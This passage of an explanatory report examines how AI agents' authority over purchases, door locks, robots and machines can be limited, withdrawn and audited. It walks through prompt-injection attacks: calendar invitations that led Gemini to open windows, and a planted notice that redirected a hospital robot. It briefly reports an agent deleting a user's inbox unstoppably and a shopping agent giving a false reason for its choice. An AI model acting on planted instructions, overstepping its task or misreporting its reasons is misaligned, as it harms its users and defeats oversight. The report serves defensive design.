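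A price limit can't catch some mistakes, because toner for the wrong printer may cost as much as toner for the right one. A precise item number would prevent that mistake, but only if the office manager knows the number or can trust whoever supplies it. The more she leaves for the agent to decide, the less useful the mandate is for checking whether it decided well.

Purchase limits also don't protect information that the agent reveals before it tries to buy anything. In Vault Whisper, the agent receives the other customer's payment methods even if nobody makes a purchase. The wallet has to protect them with its own access rules, because at that point there is no payment to refuse.

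## Whether methods made for payments work for doors, robots and machines

The office manager's other errand, letting the courier in, also needs limits, and some of the methods used for payments work here too. She can limit the agent to one door, just as she would limit it to one shop, and she can set an expiry time in both cases, but a spending cap doesn't help with a door.

How much carries over also depends on how the agent reaches the door:

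- It may administer the access control system, so that it can change who may enter where.
- It may command one lock or other device, usually through an account that its user has linked.
- It may control a robot that carries its own badge and goes through the door itself.

There is much less evidence for doors, robots and machines than for payments. It consists mainly of product announcements, pilots run by the companies that sell the equipment, a few small experiments and some proposals. None of them measures how often an agent opens the wrong door in everyday use.

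### An agent with an administrator's rights

Genea, which sells access control software, has released a server that connects AI agents to its platform through the Model Context Protocol. An administrator can unlock the loading dock with a one-sentence request. If they type "give Jordan access to the third floor", the agent finds the location and the right access group, asks for anything it can't look up, makes the change and reports it. Teams can manage people, temporary access, doors and controllers this way, according to the company's announcement in Help Net Security's *Genea brings AI agents to access control with role-based permissions*.

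Genea describes three controls. The connection stays off until an administrator enables it for both the account and the user's role. The agent inherits the user's permissions, and the system checks them on every request. Before a "high-impact action", such as deleting a user or revoking access, it shows what the change will affect and waits for confirmation.

Saltzer and Schroeder called for checking every request, and doing so gives real protection. If the manager's role covers only the front door, even a persuasive planted email can't get the assistant into the server room.

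But an assistant that inherits a person's permissions gets more access than its task requires, which violates least privilege. The manager's role covers everything she might need to do in a year, even if the errand only requires opening one door for one afternoon. If she can open the server room, a misled assistant can open it too. Genea promises that the AI never has more control than the person using it, which sets only an upper limit on its access.

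An office could narrow the agent's access without new technology. It could give the manager a second account whose role can only issue same-day passes for the front door, and enable the agent only for that role. Someone would have to set up the account, and the manager would have to remember to use it.

Administrative rights also let an assistant grant lasting access. If it adds a stranger to an access group, his badge will still work the next day, whereas unlocking a door lets him in once. Adding him to the group is closer to issuing a new payment card than to making a purchase.

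Genea's two examples of actions that need confirmation both take access away, which is a little odd because an employee deleted by mistake will complain the next morning, while someone added by mistake has no reason to. The announcement doesn't list granting access or unlocking a door among the actions that need confirmation, so a buyer should ask about both, and about where the confirmation request appears. If it appears in a chat window where the agent writes the text, a misled agent could describe the change wrongly. A trusted display is meant to prevent this.

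### One door, one courier, one afternoon

Suppose the delivery company says the paper and toner will arrive between 2 and 4 p.m. A permission modelled on an AP2 mandate could set four limits. AP2 covers only purchases, so this example illustrates how its approach might apply beyond payments.

| Limit | Value | What enforces it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | The front door | The controller, which knows which lock it is releasing | Any room behind the door that has no lock of its own |
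| Time | Today, 2 to 4 p.m. | The controller's clock | What to do with a courier who arrives at 4:10 |
| Number of openings | One | A counter in the access control system | How many people go through |
| Escort | The receptionist meets the courier and stays with him | The controller can require her badge as well | Whether she stays with him |

The assistant would draft these limits, and the manager would approve them on a trusted display. When the courier rings, the assistant presents the permission. Ordinary code compares the door, the time and the count with what the manager approved, waits for the receptionist's badge and releases the lock for a few seconds. This part of the payment method works almost unchanged for doors.

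The count needs protection against repeated requests, just as the limit of one pair of shoes does, and one-time numbers work for both. If the switch in the door frame shows that the courier didn't open the door in time, the system could treat the permission as unused. A limit of one opening is too low, though, if he has to go back to the van for a second box.

None of the four limits identifies the courier. A shop that takes cards has an account with a bank, so a payment company can compare the payee with a list, but the lock can't identify the man on the step. The manager could have the system send a one-time code to the courier's phone, but the code is a bearer credential, so the courier could forward it to anyone and that person could use it. In this example, the receptionist makes the equivalent of the payee check by looking at the parcel and the person carrying it.

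### How a calendar invitation operated a window

An agent that controls only a few devices can still do harm with them. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, attacked Google's Gemini assistants on the web, on phones and in Google Assistant. In these products, a language model plans the steps of a request and passes them to smaller agents, each with tools for one service, such as Gmail, Google Calendar or Google Home. The attack on a home went as follows:

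1. The attacker sends the victim an email or a calendar invitation with instructions written into it, for example in the subject line.
2. The victim later asks Gemini about her emails or meetings.
3. Gemini reads the invitation to answer her, and the planted instructions become part of the conversation.
4. Gemini follows them and uses its access to the home's devices to open the windows or switch on the boiler.

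As in the shopping attacks, the real assistant acts with valid permission, because the victim linked the windows to Gemini herself. A useful limit would have to restrict the circumstances in which the assistant can act, for example by letting it open the windows only when someone is at home and has just asked for it.

The researchers demonstrated 14 attacks, including some that streamed video of the user through Zoom or deleted her appointments. They tested them only on their own accounts and in their own surroundings. The work shows that these attacks were possible against a widely used product in early 2025, but it isn't evidence that burglars have used them.

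Nassi and colleagues rate harm using a method adapted from a car security standard. The method is useful beyond this case because it separates how hard an action is to undo from how dangerous it is. Financial, operational, safety and privacy harm are each rated on their own scale, and the overall impact is the highest of the four ratings. The operational scale measures reversibility. Switching a light on or off is minor because the user can easily switch it back. On the safety scale, activating a boiler is moderate, while opening a window is severe because a burglar could climb in.

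The rating then combines impact with likelihood, which is the average of six factors scored from 0 to 3. As an illustration, take an attack that needs only a laptop and no special skill, takes less than a day to prepare and works at any time. Each of those four factors scores 3. It also needs the victim's email address and an everyday question from her about her meetings, which score 2 each:

(3 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2) ÷ 6 ≈ 2.7

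A score of 2.4 or higher counts as "very likely", which combined with a severe impact gives a very high risk. If the scale measured only how easily the user can close the window again, the impact would be minor and the risk medium. Opening the window costs no money, but it ranks above the $180 that the runner lost on extra shoes, which is a moderate loss on the financial scale.

The researchers rated 73% of the threats they analysed as high to critical risk, and judged that suitable defences could reduce this to between very low and medium. They reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. Google says that it then added more user confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web links and classifiers to detect planted instructions, and that all users had these defences before the paper came out. Google calls the techniques "theoretical", which is hard to reconcile with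 recorded demonstrations on live products.

Stricter link handling doesn't stop an agent from opening a window. If a classifier misses the planted text, the remaining defence is the confirmation request, which depends on the user reading it. The decision is at least easy, since a request to open the windows is strange when she has only asked about her meetings.

### When doing nothing is also a failure

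Payment systems can usually refuse when in doubt, because the worst result of refusing is normally a delayed purchase. An agent that looks after a home or a machine can't rely on that rule, because refusing to act may also be dangerous.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PromptShield Home*, tested this with short videos acted out in a home with a smart speaker, lights, cameras and a television. In 14 of the 17 clips the right decision was to do nothing, or at most to ask the user, for example because the apparent command came from the television or somebody was doing yoga and hadn't fallen. The other three showed two genuine commands and a real fall. A selection of the results:

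| System | Acted when it should not have (of 14) | Acted when it should have (of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple detectors for wake words, poses and on-screen text | 14 | 3 |
| A vision model | 0 | 0 |
| The same model with speech transcripts | 4 | 0 |
| Three models with separate roles | 0 | 0 |
| A judge choosing between two models' decisions | 1 | 1 |

Every set-up with an AI model missed the fall. The three models with separate roles still had the highest accuracy, 82%, because they blocked every action and most clips called for none. Zhang and colleagues therefore report wrong actions and missed actions separately.

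The study is a small pilot. Only three clips called for action, so one decision changes the success rate by 33 percentage points. The researchers also wrote down what the simple detectors would do in each scene instead of running them, and every scene contained something that would set one off. Even so, anyone testing an agent that controls doors should count the people it wrongly kept out as well as the people it wrongly let in.

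One proposal is to combine the two kinds of system, using a sensitive physical sensor to detect possible falls and an AI model to filter out false alarms. Together, the simple detectors and the vision model would get 94% of the clips right if a selector always picked the correct one for each clip, but nobody has built that selector.

### Robots with their own badges

In 2024 the lock maker ASSA ABLOY and the robotics company Boston Dynamics announced a system that lets Spot, a four-legged patrol robot, unlock and open automated doors, as Security Sales & Integration's *ASSA ABLOY and Boston Dynamics Partner to Increase Spot Robot Security Patrols* (2024) reported.

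The most detailed account of such a system in use concerns ANYmal, a four-legged inspection robot from the Swiss company ANYbotics. Closed doors had confined it to single rooms or zones at some industrial sites. ANYbotics worked with dormakaba, which makes doors and access systems, and with LEGIC, which makes credential technology. Veloso (2026), in *ANYbotics adds door access for ANYmal inspection robots*, describes two ways through:

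- At a door that needs no credential, a radar sensor detects the robot and triggers a motor that opens the door. The door closes after the robot has passed.
- At a locked door, the robot presents a digital credential from a LEGIC module that it carries. Dormakaba's management software, exos, compares the request with permissions set in advance, decides whether to unlock the door and logs the movement.

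The companies tested the locked-door version at GE Vernova's Whitegate power plant in County Cork, Ireland. They say the robot worked there for several weeks, repeatedly passed through controlled doors and completed its inspection routes without human help. ANYbotics planned to sell the module as an add-on later in 2026.

This is a better arrangement than giving an assistant the manager's login. The robot has its own identity, so the access control system can tell it apart from the staff. The plant can restrict it to the doors on its route and cancel its badge without affecting anyone else's. South's case for delegation over impersonation applies here with little change, and the plant could act on it using the kind of access system it already has for employees.

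The pilot is weaker evidence about security. Veloso relies on the companies' statements and gives no count of passages or refusals. The robot follows planned routes, and nothing in the account suggests that it takes free-text instructions, so the pilot didn't test whether a badge can restrain a misled agent. The exos software can check whether ANYmal is allowed to use a door but not whether it has a good reason to, so if an attacker redirected the robot, every door on its list would still open.

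Dormakaba has also begun a pilot with Terra Robotics to test a cleaning robot with automatic doors at dormakaba's site in Ennepetal, Germany. SecurityInfoWatch's *dormakaba, Terra Robotics Test Access Solutions for Autonomous Robots* (2026) reported the pilot on 30 November. According to Moneycab's *Dormakaba testet mit Terra Robotics Zugangslösungen für Roboter*, the building's operator keeps control of the access rights, and the companies want to turn what they learn into products for selected industries. They have not announced any results.

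Payment networks have shared rules for cards and tokens, but there is no finished equivalent for robots and doors. Work on an international standard for connecting robots to lifts and automatic doorways began on 13 November 2025, according to the project entry in *Robotics*, from the German standards body DIN.

### An action can be safe and still unauthorised

Robot developers have long worried about collisions and excessive force. Robots that plan with a language model also need a check on whether anyone asked for what they are doing. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a hospital robot sent to deliver medicine to Nurse Station 101. Its camera picks up a printed notice saying that Station 101 is closed and that all packages should go to Station 103, and the language model treats this as a change of plan. The robot can reach Station 103 without hitting anyone, so a check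 that covers only physical danger allows the trip, and the medicine goes to the wrong station.

AuthGuard-R adds a separate check for authority. Before the robot starts, an operator signs a mission that names the robot, the permitted actions, objects and areas, the time window and the level of approval required. The language model may propose any plan it likes, but the robot carries out an action only if two independent checks accept it. In the paper's notation, an action *a* in state *s* at time *t* has to satisfy both

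*S*(*s*, *a*) = 1 and *a* ∈ Π<sub>M</sub>(*s*, *t*)

The first condition is that the action is safe given the robot's position and surroundings. The second is that mission *M* permits the action in that state at that time. Driving to Station 103 is safe, but the mission doesn't permit it. Driving down the approved corridor while a patient is standing in the way is permitted but unsafe.

The design also labels every piece of information by its source. Only an operator or supervisor can set the destination. A trusted sensor can update the robot's position or report an obstacle, but text that the camera reads can't change the mission. The robot can be stricter about false statements than a shopping agent can, because the hospital already knows where the medicine should go. These rules also make the robot somewhat less flexible. If the notice is genuine and Station 101 has closed, the robot can't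 deliver the medicine until somebody signs a new mission.

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the design with two language models as planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. In 240 attack trials, the planners followed a planted change to the mission 109 times, and AuthGuard-R rejected all 109 resulting actions. It also blocked eleven hand-built attacks on the protocol and its rules.

The planners' 45% failure rate is more informative than the perfect score. A program that compares a proposed destination with a signed one should reject every mismatch, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the code works as intended. It doesn't show how often the gate would delay a legitimate delivery in a hospital. The researchers call the results preliminary and haven't yet run the system in a simulator or on a robot.

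They also acknowledge that a robot has to estimate where it is, whereas a payment message states the payee and the amount exactly. If its software confuses two rooms, the robot can deliver to the wrong one while the gate registers a permitted action in a permitted place. The signature remains valid in that case. It also doesn't protect against an operator signing a mission that is too broad.

Machines that stay in one place need the separate safety check just as much. Suppose a plant engineer signs a permission for an agent to start a pump once between 2 and 4 p.m., and at 3 p.m. a technician has the casing open. The permission is genuine and the agent has read nothing hostile, but starting the pump could injure her. The runner's agent's $115 payment for shoes, by contrast, is about as harmless at 3 p.m. as at 2 p.m. A permission signed in advance can't describe the machine's state when the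 agent acts, so the safety check has to read current sensors and be able to stop even an authorised action. It should not depend on the agent's description of the situation.

### Robots that visit other people's buildings

At Whitegate, one plant controls the doors and decides what the robot may do. A delivery robot that replaced the courier would belong to another company, and the office would have no record of it. The office would be in a position closer to that of a shop that receives an order from an unknown agent.

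*The Internet of Collaborating Things* (Hanafy, Sehatbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) proposes how a building might admit a visiting robot. The robot joins the building's network and presents its credentials and an attestation, which is evidence that it is running the software it is supposed to run. If both pass, the building issues short-lived capability tokens for what the robot needs, such as the indoor map and one smart lock. Software that relays messages between the devices checks the tokens on every request, and the building revokes them when the robot leaves. The same method could let a babysitter view the baby monitor on her phone during her visit but not change its settings.

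These tokens are capabilities in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense, and they suit the errand far better than a master key. They come closer to least privilege than Genea's inherited rights because they cover only one visit.

AP2 has a person sign the limits, whereas Hanafy and colleagues want administrators to state general aims and AI agents to turn these into specific permissions, with no human involvement while the system is running. They argue that people can't configure every encounter by hand once buildings contain very large numbers of devices. That may be right, but their approach has a language model write the permissions. A visiting device could describe itself in a way that leads the building's agent to grant too much access, and the resulting tokens would all be valid. The paper calls for the system to validate the agents' decisions and lists verifying them among the open research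 problems.

Attestation can show that the delivery company's software is unmodified, but unmodified software can still follow a misleading sign in the corridor. The paper sets out a position and a first architecture, with no test results from a real building.

### What happens after the door opens

A payment goes to one payee, but an open door admits anyone close enough to walk through. The system can correctly verify a courier's pass or a robot's badge and still let in the person walking behind. Robots may make this worse, because an employee might ask a stranger who he is visiting, while an inspection robot on a fixed route probably won't. Counting how often the door opens doesn't solve this, since five people can enter during one opening. Turnstiles, cameras that count people or a receptionist can help, and all work independently of the agent's permission.

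Permission to enter a building also doesn't control what the visitor does inside. The agent's permission is used up once the runner's payment goes through, but after the courier is let in, he can photograph a screen or pick up a laptop. Locks on inner doors divide the building into smaller areas, but they can't control what he does within one of them. When the visitor is a person, the practical solution is to have someone escort him.

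A robot could be easier to supervise than a courier in this respect, because AuthGuard-R checks each action. A mission can allow a robot to use a corridor but forbid it to record video there. But on a visiting robot, those checks would run on the delivery company's machine. The office would have to trust that company, with attestation as supporting evidence, or rely on its own doors to limit where the robot can go.

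Payments have no equivalent to leaving a building. If a card network fails, banks can decline purchases until it recovers, which inconveniences customers, but people must be able to leave a building even when its access system fails. That is why, in the system Brennan describes, a motion sensor or push bar releases the door from the inside without a badge. The courier's permission should therefore control only his entry. If it expires at 4 p.m. and he is still unpacking toner at 4:05, he has to be able to walk out. No agent should be able to disable that exit, even with an administrator's login, and the safest way to ensure this is to use hardware that works without the management software.

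In a fire, people must be able to get out, but fire doors have to close behind them to hold back smoke and flames. Whitegate's maintenance engineer valued the robot's door system partly because, unlike propping the doors open, it kept the fire barriers intact.

Robots complicate this because their usual response to danger is to stop, and a robot that stops in a doorway can hold a fire door open and block the way out. Chepuri and Srivastava mention attackers who repeat false warnings to keep a robot stationary, and such an attacker might wait until the robot is halfway through a doorway. A safety check for a robot that uses doors needs a rule about where the robot may stop. In a doorway, it should normally finish crossing or back out before stopping.

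## Whether permission can be withdrawn in time

When an agent starts doing the wrong thing, its owner will want to withdraw its permission. How much harm the agent does first depends on how long it takes somebody to notice and how long the credential keeps working after that.

Summer Yue saw that her agent was deleting her inbox but couldn't stop it from her phone. The office manager could cancel a mistaken subscription in a minute, but she may not see the charge until her card statement arrives. Most of the evidence concerns the delay between noticing a problem and stopping it, because engineers can design and measure that delay. The time it takes to notice depends on alerts, habits and how strange the action looks, and there is little data on it for agents.

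### What each minute costs

Suppose the assistant gets stuck in a loop and orders a $30 box of paper four times a minute while the manager is in a meeting. After 20 minutes she comes out and sees the notifications, and she needs another two minutes to suspend the assistant's payment token. A simple formula gives the most she can lose:

loss ≤ the smaller of *B* and *r* × *v* × *t*

Here *B* is the remaining budget, *r* is the number of purchases per minute, *v* is the most the agent can spend on one purchase and *t* is the number of minutes until it stops. Without a budget, she could lose 4 × $30 × 22 = $2,640. With a $200 budget, she can lose at most $200. If each order is $30, she would lose $180, because a seventh order would exceed the budget.

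By the same formula, she would save more by shortening the delay before the alert reaches her. Getting the alert ten minutes earlier would save $1,200, while suspending the token in one minute instead of two would save $120.

At $120 a minute, the assistant reaches the $200 limit in 100 seconds. Suspending its token keeps the loss below $200 only if she notices the problem and acts before then, which is unlikely during a meeting. She has a much better chance with a slower agent, such as one that wrongly orders a single $30 box each day and would take about a week to spend $200.

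The calculation doesn't work for a door, because the first opening can do all the harm, so a limit of one opening doesn't prevent it. If the lock releases for five seconds, she would have to notice and react in that time. Nobody can put a sensible figure on *v* either, since the damage depends on who walks in and what is in the room, and it can keep growing after the permission has ended. For doors, most of the effort therefore has to go into checks before the opening. Revocation is still useful against lasting access, such as a badge that would work again the next morning.

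### Ways to withdraw a credential

| Method | How it works | Longest delay after someone cancels | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short expiry | The credential stops working by itself | The rest of its lifetime | The agent must keep renewing it, and a long job may stop halfway |
| Cancellation list | Each shop, lock or service regularly downloads a list of cancelled credentials | The time between downloads | Checks rely on a list that may be out of date |
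| Live status check | The shop, lock or service asks the issuer before each use | Almost none | Every action takes slightly longer, and none can go ahead if the issuer is unreachable |
| Suspending a payment token | The token provider stops linking the token to the card | Until the next payment request | It stops only payments made with that token |

Short expiry is the only one of these methods that works when nobody has noticed a problem. The OpenID Foundation's *Response to NIST Request for Information* (2026), sent to the US standards agency in March, recommends that most agents' tokens expire within minutes. It cites first-hand reports of companies storing four-month tokens for their agents, which are effectively permanent keys.

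The submission attributes many of the risks of agents to how organisations manage trust, including weak ways of revoking credentials, rather than to faulty encryption. It describes revocation as slow and unreliable where agents hold persistent API keys or long-lived tokens. This testimony comes from people who work on identity systems and includes no estimate of how many companies have the problem.

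Making a token expire protects little if the agent can renew it automatically, because a misled agent will also renew its token. The OpenID Foundation therefore wants every renewal to require a fresh decision on whether the agent still needs access. Software could make that decision, for example by checking that the task is still open, so the manager wouldn't have to approve a renewal every few minutes.

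Even a token that expires in a few minutes may last too long for a fast agent. South considers expiry times poorly suited to such agents and suggests limiting the number of actions instead. In the example above, a five-minute token allows 20 purchases worth $600, while a token that works three times limits spending to $90, no matter how fast the agent acts or how late the manager notices. However, someone has to guess how many actions a legitimate job will need.

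Live checks also reduce privacy, because the issuer learns where and when the agent uses each credential. A cancellation list avoids this, since every lock or service downloads the same list.

The manager can restore a suspended payment token if the alarm was false, but she would have to set up a new one if she had deleted it.

### What cancellation doesn't reach

Cancelling a token doesn't undo a payment that the issuer has already approved, so the shop can still collect the money. The manager has to ask the shop to cancel the order, or dispute the charge later. x402 payments are even harder to stop or reverse, because a seller can normally submit a signed authorisation until it expires, and no bank can take the money back.

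Subscriptions can also continue after permission is withdrawn. If the assistant signed up for monthly toner deliveries, the shop may hold its own token for the manager's card, separate from the one the assistant used. Replacing the card may not cancel that token. Even if the charge fails, she may owe the money under the contract, so she has to cancel the subscription as well as the payment.

The assistant may also have passed some of its authority to another agent. Suppose it asked a price-comparison agent to look at the office's past orders and gave it read-only access to the shop account. South describes two ways to do this:

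- The assistant asks a central server for a narrower token. The server has a record of the new token and can cancel it along with the original, but every handover takes extra time.
- The assistant makes a narrower version of its own token without contacting anyone. Some token formats, such as Macaroons and Biscuits, allow this. It is fast and works without a connection, but the issuer may not know that the new version exists.

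South calls revocation in such chains largely unsolved. When a user cuts off the first agent, there is no clear and immediate way to cancel the tokens further down. The shop could refuse a token derived from a cancelled one, but only if it knows about the cancellation, which again requires an up-to-date list, a live check or a message from the issuer.

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework is a standard for sending such messages in close to real time. Another of the foundation's protocols, OpenID Provider Commands, lets the service that manages a user's login send other services a command to end that user's session. If every company in the chain supported these standards, the manager would not have to contact each one herself.

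If a user's assistant logs in with her own password, she must change the password to cut the assistant off, which may also disconnect her phone and any other agent that uses it. The OpenID Foundation wants a "kill switch" that withdraws one agent's identity without affecting the user's account or her other agents. This is possible only if the agent has its own identity.

The effects of an agent's actions can continue after its credentials are revoked. If an agent added a stranger to a building access group, disabling the agent doesn't disable the stranger's badge, and cancelling the badge doesn't remove him if he is already inside. Similarly, if an agent has started a pump, withdrawing its permission to start the pump doesn't stop it, so someone has to send a separate stop command.

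To cut off her assistant completely, the office manager would therefore have to:

1. suspend its payment token and disable its role in the access control system;
2. stop the program itself, using a control that doesn't depend on the model obeying a message;
3. unlink its shop accounts and cancel any refresh tokens, which are credentials for obtaining new access tokens;
4. look for pending orders, subscriptions, new badges and permissions it passed to other agents.

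She should prepare for the first two steps before she lets the assistant run alone. The OpenID Foundation warns that an agent may still hold working refresh tokens or background permissions after its task ends, so the third step is necessary even when nothing has gone wrong. South adds that the agent's registration can remain after a revocation, and recommends deleting its identity once nobody needs it.

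### How long leaked software keys keep working

The best measurements of slow revocation come from software. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* (2026) reports on passwords, API keys and other secrets it found in public code on GitHub. In January 2026, GitGuardian retested secrets it had confirmed as working in 2022, and 64% still worked. The figure had been nearly 70% a year earlier, so owners had withdrawn fewer than one in ten of the secrets that still worked then.

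Of the secrets found in 2023, 66% still worked, compared with 70% of those found in 2024 and 77% of those found in 2025. These are different groups of secrets, so the figures don't show exactly how any one group changes over time. But they suggest that owners either withdraw a secret fairly soon or tend to leave it active for years.

GitGuardian sells tools for finding and managing leaked secrets, so it benefits when the problem looks serious. The retest also covers only secrets it could check automatically, and GitGuardian estimates that about 10% of working secrets give access only to something of little value, such as a test system. Even so, a figure of 64% after four years is hard to explain away.

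GitGuardian explains that teams copy the same key into several programs, build systems and packaged software, and share it with suppliers. Cancelling it may break all of them, so many teams do nothing. This accounts for far more of the delay than the time it takes to cancel a key. A key that only one agent uses would be much easier to cancel, because its owner would know what would stop working.

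Warning the owners of leaked credentials doesn't always help. In a joint study with Google, GitGuardian found leaked private keys that matched the certificates websites use to prove their identity. GitGuardian sent more than 4,000 warning emails to 600 organisations, and fewer than 10% responded. The issuers of the certificates eventually revoked them. A bank or token provider can likewise suspend a payment token without waiting for the owner, which is useful when the owner is unavailable.

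Agents add to the number of exposed keys. GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets in public configuration files for the Model Context Protocol in 2025. Of these, 2,117 worked when the company found them. Some setup guides for the protocol tell users to put their keys directly into those files.

Payment tokens should be much faster to withdraw than these keys, because each payment passes through the token provider and the shop doesn't need to change its software. This follows from their design, but measured times for suspending an agent's token would be better evidence.

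### How long locks take to learn of a change

According to Allegion (2026), which makes Schlage locks, Wi-Fi locks have typically checked in on a fixed schedule, such as every 12 or 24 hours. If the manager cancels a pass at a random moment, a lock that checks in once a day will receive the cancellation 12 hours later on average, and up to 24. The courier's visit from 2 to 4 p.m. would probably be over by then. His pass should carry its own expiry time, which the lock can compare with its clock without checking in.

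In August 2026 Allegion announced locks with a permanent Wi-Fi connection, which it says allows access to be revoked immediately. Locks use less power when they connect only occasionally, but Allegion says the batteries in its new locks last more than a year under suggested use. Both claims come from a press release for the product.

Many hotel locks have had no network connection. *Electronic Keycard Access Locks* (Crum, 2005) describes Saflok's battery-powered hotel locks, which change their code when someone inserts a new keycard. The next guest's card therefore cancels the previous guest's. If the room stays empty, the old card may keep working unless it has an expiry date.

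Repairing locks takes far longer than cancelling one card. In March 2024 security researchers disclosed Unsaflok, a set of flaws in Saflok locks, now a dormakaba product. An attacker could open every room in a hotel with one pair of forged keycards. Hackster's *A Vulnerability in Hotel RFID Door Locks Opens All Rooms* reports that the flaws affected more than three million locks in 131 countries, and that the researchers found them in 2022.

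The attacker needed one real card from the hotel to make the forgeries. An expired card was good enough, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2024-29916* (2024), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's cybersecurity institute. Expiry normally protects a hotel when a guest forgets to return a card, but it didn't help here because the attacker used the old card only to make new ones. Cancelling individual cards wouldn't have helped either, so the hotel had to change how its locks recognised a genuine card.

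Dormakaba began upgrading hotels in November 2023. By March 2024, hotels had updated or replaced about 36% of the affected locks, according to Zeus News. That left roughly 1.9 million vulnerable locks more than a year after the discovery. Staff had to update or replace each lock, reissue all the keycards and upgrade the card encoders and the front-desk software.

By August 2026, dormakaba's security page for these locks, *System 6000™, Ambiance™, and Community™*, listed several later notices, including one from that month on further research into older Saflok systems. The company recommends that customers fix the flaw as soon as possible and says it knows of no reported attacks that used the flaw. The page gives no updated figure for how many locks hotels have repaired.

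Unsaflok did not involve AI agents, and hotel locks are probably among the slowest to update because so many are standalone. Office systems can also be slow to update. Dormakaba took almost two years to fix a set of flaws in one of its access control systems, according to heise online's *Access control systems*. The company told heise that it had released the fixes gradually with its regular updates and that the process included field tests. An office that gives an agent control of its doors should therefore not count on a quick repair if somebody finds a flaw in the locks.

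### When the network fails

A lock that needs a live check can't verify any card when the network is down. Its designers must choose whether it then accepts credentials it can't check (failing open) or refuses them (failing closed). The OpenID Foundation says that agent systems must fail closed when they can't verify whom to trust, and shouldn't silently fall back on stored keys.

Requiring a live check before each payment causes little inconvenience when an agent shops online, because the shop and the bank need a network for the sale anyway. It causes more in a physical shop, where a terminal that requires the check can't take cards during an outage. Some terminals, such as those on aircraft, accept cards without a connection and send the payments later, so they can accept a card or token that its owner has already cancelled.

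The same rule, applied to every badge in an office, would lock staff out whenever the network failed. Putting the server in the building would solve part of the problem. In the design by Hanafy and colleagues, software on local devices checks a visiting robot's permissions. Those checks could continue without an internet connection as long as the building's network still worked.

An office could also let employees' badges work from a stored list during an outage but require a live check for any permission that an agent issued or presented. If the network was down at 3 p.m., the receptionist would then have to let the courier in herself.

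The stored list needs a time limit as well. Otherwise, someone with a cancelled badge could keep it working by disconnecting the controller before the cancellation arrives. If the controller rejects any list more than four hours old, the badge will work for at most four more hours, but an outage longer than that will also lock out employees with valid badges.

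## Whether records can show what was authorised and who decided

After the office manager cuts off her assistant, she has to find out what it did and why. For that she needs an audit record, which shows who authorised an action, what the agent did and what happened. She can use it to identify which orders to cancel, and it may affect whether she gets her money back. According to *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, disputes between customers and agent companies will depend on what the user said, what the agent understood and what records exist.

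### What a signature proves about one pair of shoes

A useful record links the person's instruction, the limits derived from it, what the agent read, what it did and the real-world result. Suppose the runner had asked for the cheapest pair that fits and now disputes the charge. Her agent bought the $115 pair because Northside falsely listed the $80 pair as unavailable.

| Part of the record | In this purchase | What a signature proves | What stays open |
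|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Buy the cheapest pair that fits" | Nothing, unless her words are part of what she signed | Whether "cheapest" was a wish or a condition |
| Limits | Two shops, two models, $120, 24 hours | Her key approved exactly these terms | Whether she read them and whether they match her words |
| What the agent read | Northside's page | Nothing, because nobody signed the page | Whether the $80 pair was in stock |
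| What the agent did | It put the $115 pair in the cart and signed | The agent's key approved this cart | Why it chose that pair |
| What happened | Northside took $115 and sent a parcel | The shop and the processor reported a sale, as in AP2's receipts | Whether the right shoes were in the box |

The signed parts of this record make the purchase look faultless, and none of them contains the false statement. Without a copy of the page, the agent appears to have ignored the runner's request, and the agent's company gets the blame. If the agent's software saved a copy, as the A-VIP defence does, the runner could compare it with Northside's stock records, but Northside could still claim that the company had altered it. If Northside signed the page, the signature would prove what the shop said, but not that it was true.

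*When the first agent purchase gets disputed*, a newsletter article from TinyFish, which sells AI agents, calls for records of how the agent interpreted its limits and why it preferred one option. A record of how it interpreted its limits would help. The model's own explanation of its choice is much weaker evidence, because a model can give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with the choice, as Debi and Zhu's shopping agent did.

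According to TinyFish's *The dispute file is the spec*, a dispute file also needs the shop's refund and cancellation terms from the time of purchase, since the shop may change them later. The file must also be readable by a bank employee, and a log of API calls usually isn't.

Many of these records already exist, but in different companies' systems. According to a legal article on Mondaq, the practical problem is authenticating them, preserving them, linking them to one transaction and producing them on request. Early in a dispute, it can be hard to tell whether a charge came from a genuine agent that misread its instructions, a genuine agent under a criminal's control or a criminal's agent posing as a genuine one.

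### Mastercard's Verifiable Intent

Mastercard and Google developed Verifiable Intent to give the customer, the shop and the bank one shared account of what the customer authorised. Fourez (2026), in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*, Mastercard's announcement, says that it confirms who the cardholder is, captures her instructions and records the dealings between agent and merchant that led to the purchase. A summary by Legal Context Protocol describes three signed layers:

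1. The card's issuer signs a credential that links the customer's identity to her card. It lasts about a year.
2. The customer signs her limits, such as the amount, the types of merchant, the region and the period. This layer lasts about 15 minutes if she is present, or between 24 hours and 30 days if the agent will act alone.
3. If it acts alone, the agent signs a record of what it did. This layer lasts about five minutes.

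Each layer builds on the one before, so a bank can trace the agent's purchase back to the cardholder. The short lifetimes limit when the agent can use a permission, but it remains readable after it expires. A dispute may begin weeks later, so somebody has to store the signed data and the public keys needed to check it.

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent*, the project's own introduction, describes the chain as giving cryptographic evidence that the agent stayed within the scope a human delegated. In the runner's case the agent did stay within that scope, so the evidence would favour the shop. Pico (2026), writing on a vendor's blog, reports that the specification separates proof of authorisation from proof that the agent can be trusted.

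The chain also leaves out the circumstances of the purchase. According to a proposal submitted to the IETF, which develops internet standards, Verifiable Intent's limits do not tie the agent's action to conditions at the time it acts. This gap would matter more for machines than for purchases, as with the pump that a technician had open.

In March 2026 Mastercard published the specification with sample code and planned to build it into Agent Pay "in the coming months". A June copy of the project's introduction still calls it a draft, version 0.1. Neither document describes a real dispute that the records helped to settle.

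### American Express's Intent Intelligence

American Express published its own framework on 13 October 2026. It differs from Mastercard's mainly in when the issuer learns what the customer wants. With Intent Intelligence, the issuer receives her approved instructions before the agent buys anything, as The Paypers' *American Express publishes Intent Intelligence framework* explains:

1. Software called the Create Intent API captures her instructions and limits, for example the merchant, the maximum budget and her preferences.
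2. She proves her identity and approves what the agent has captured.
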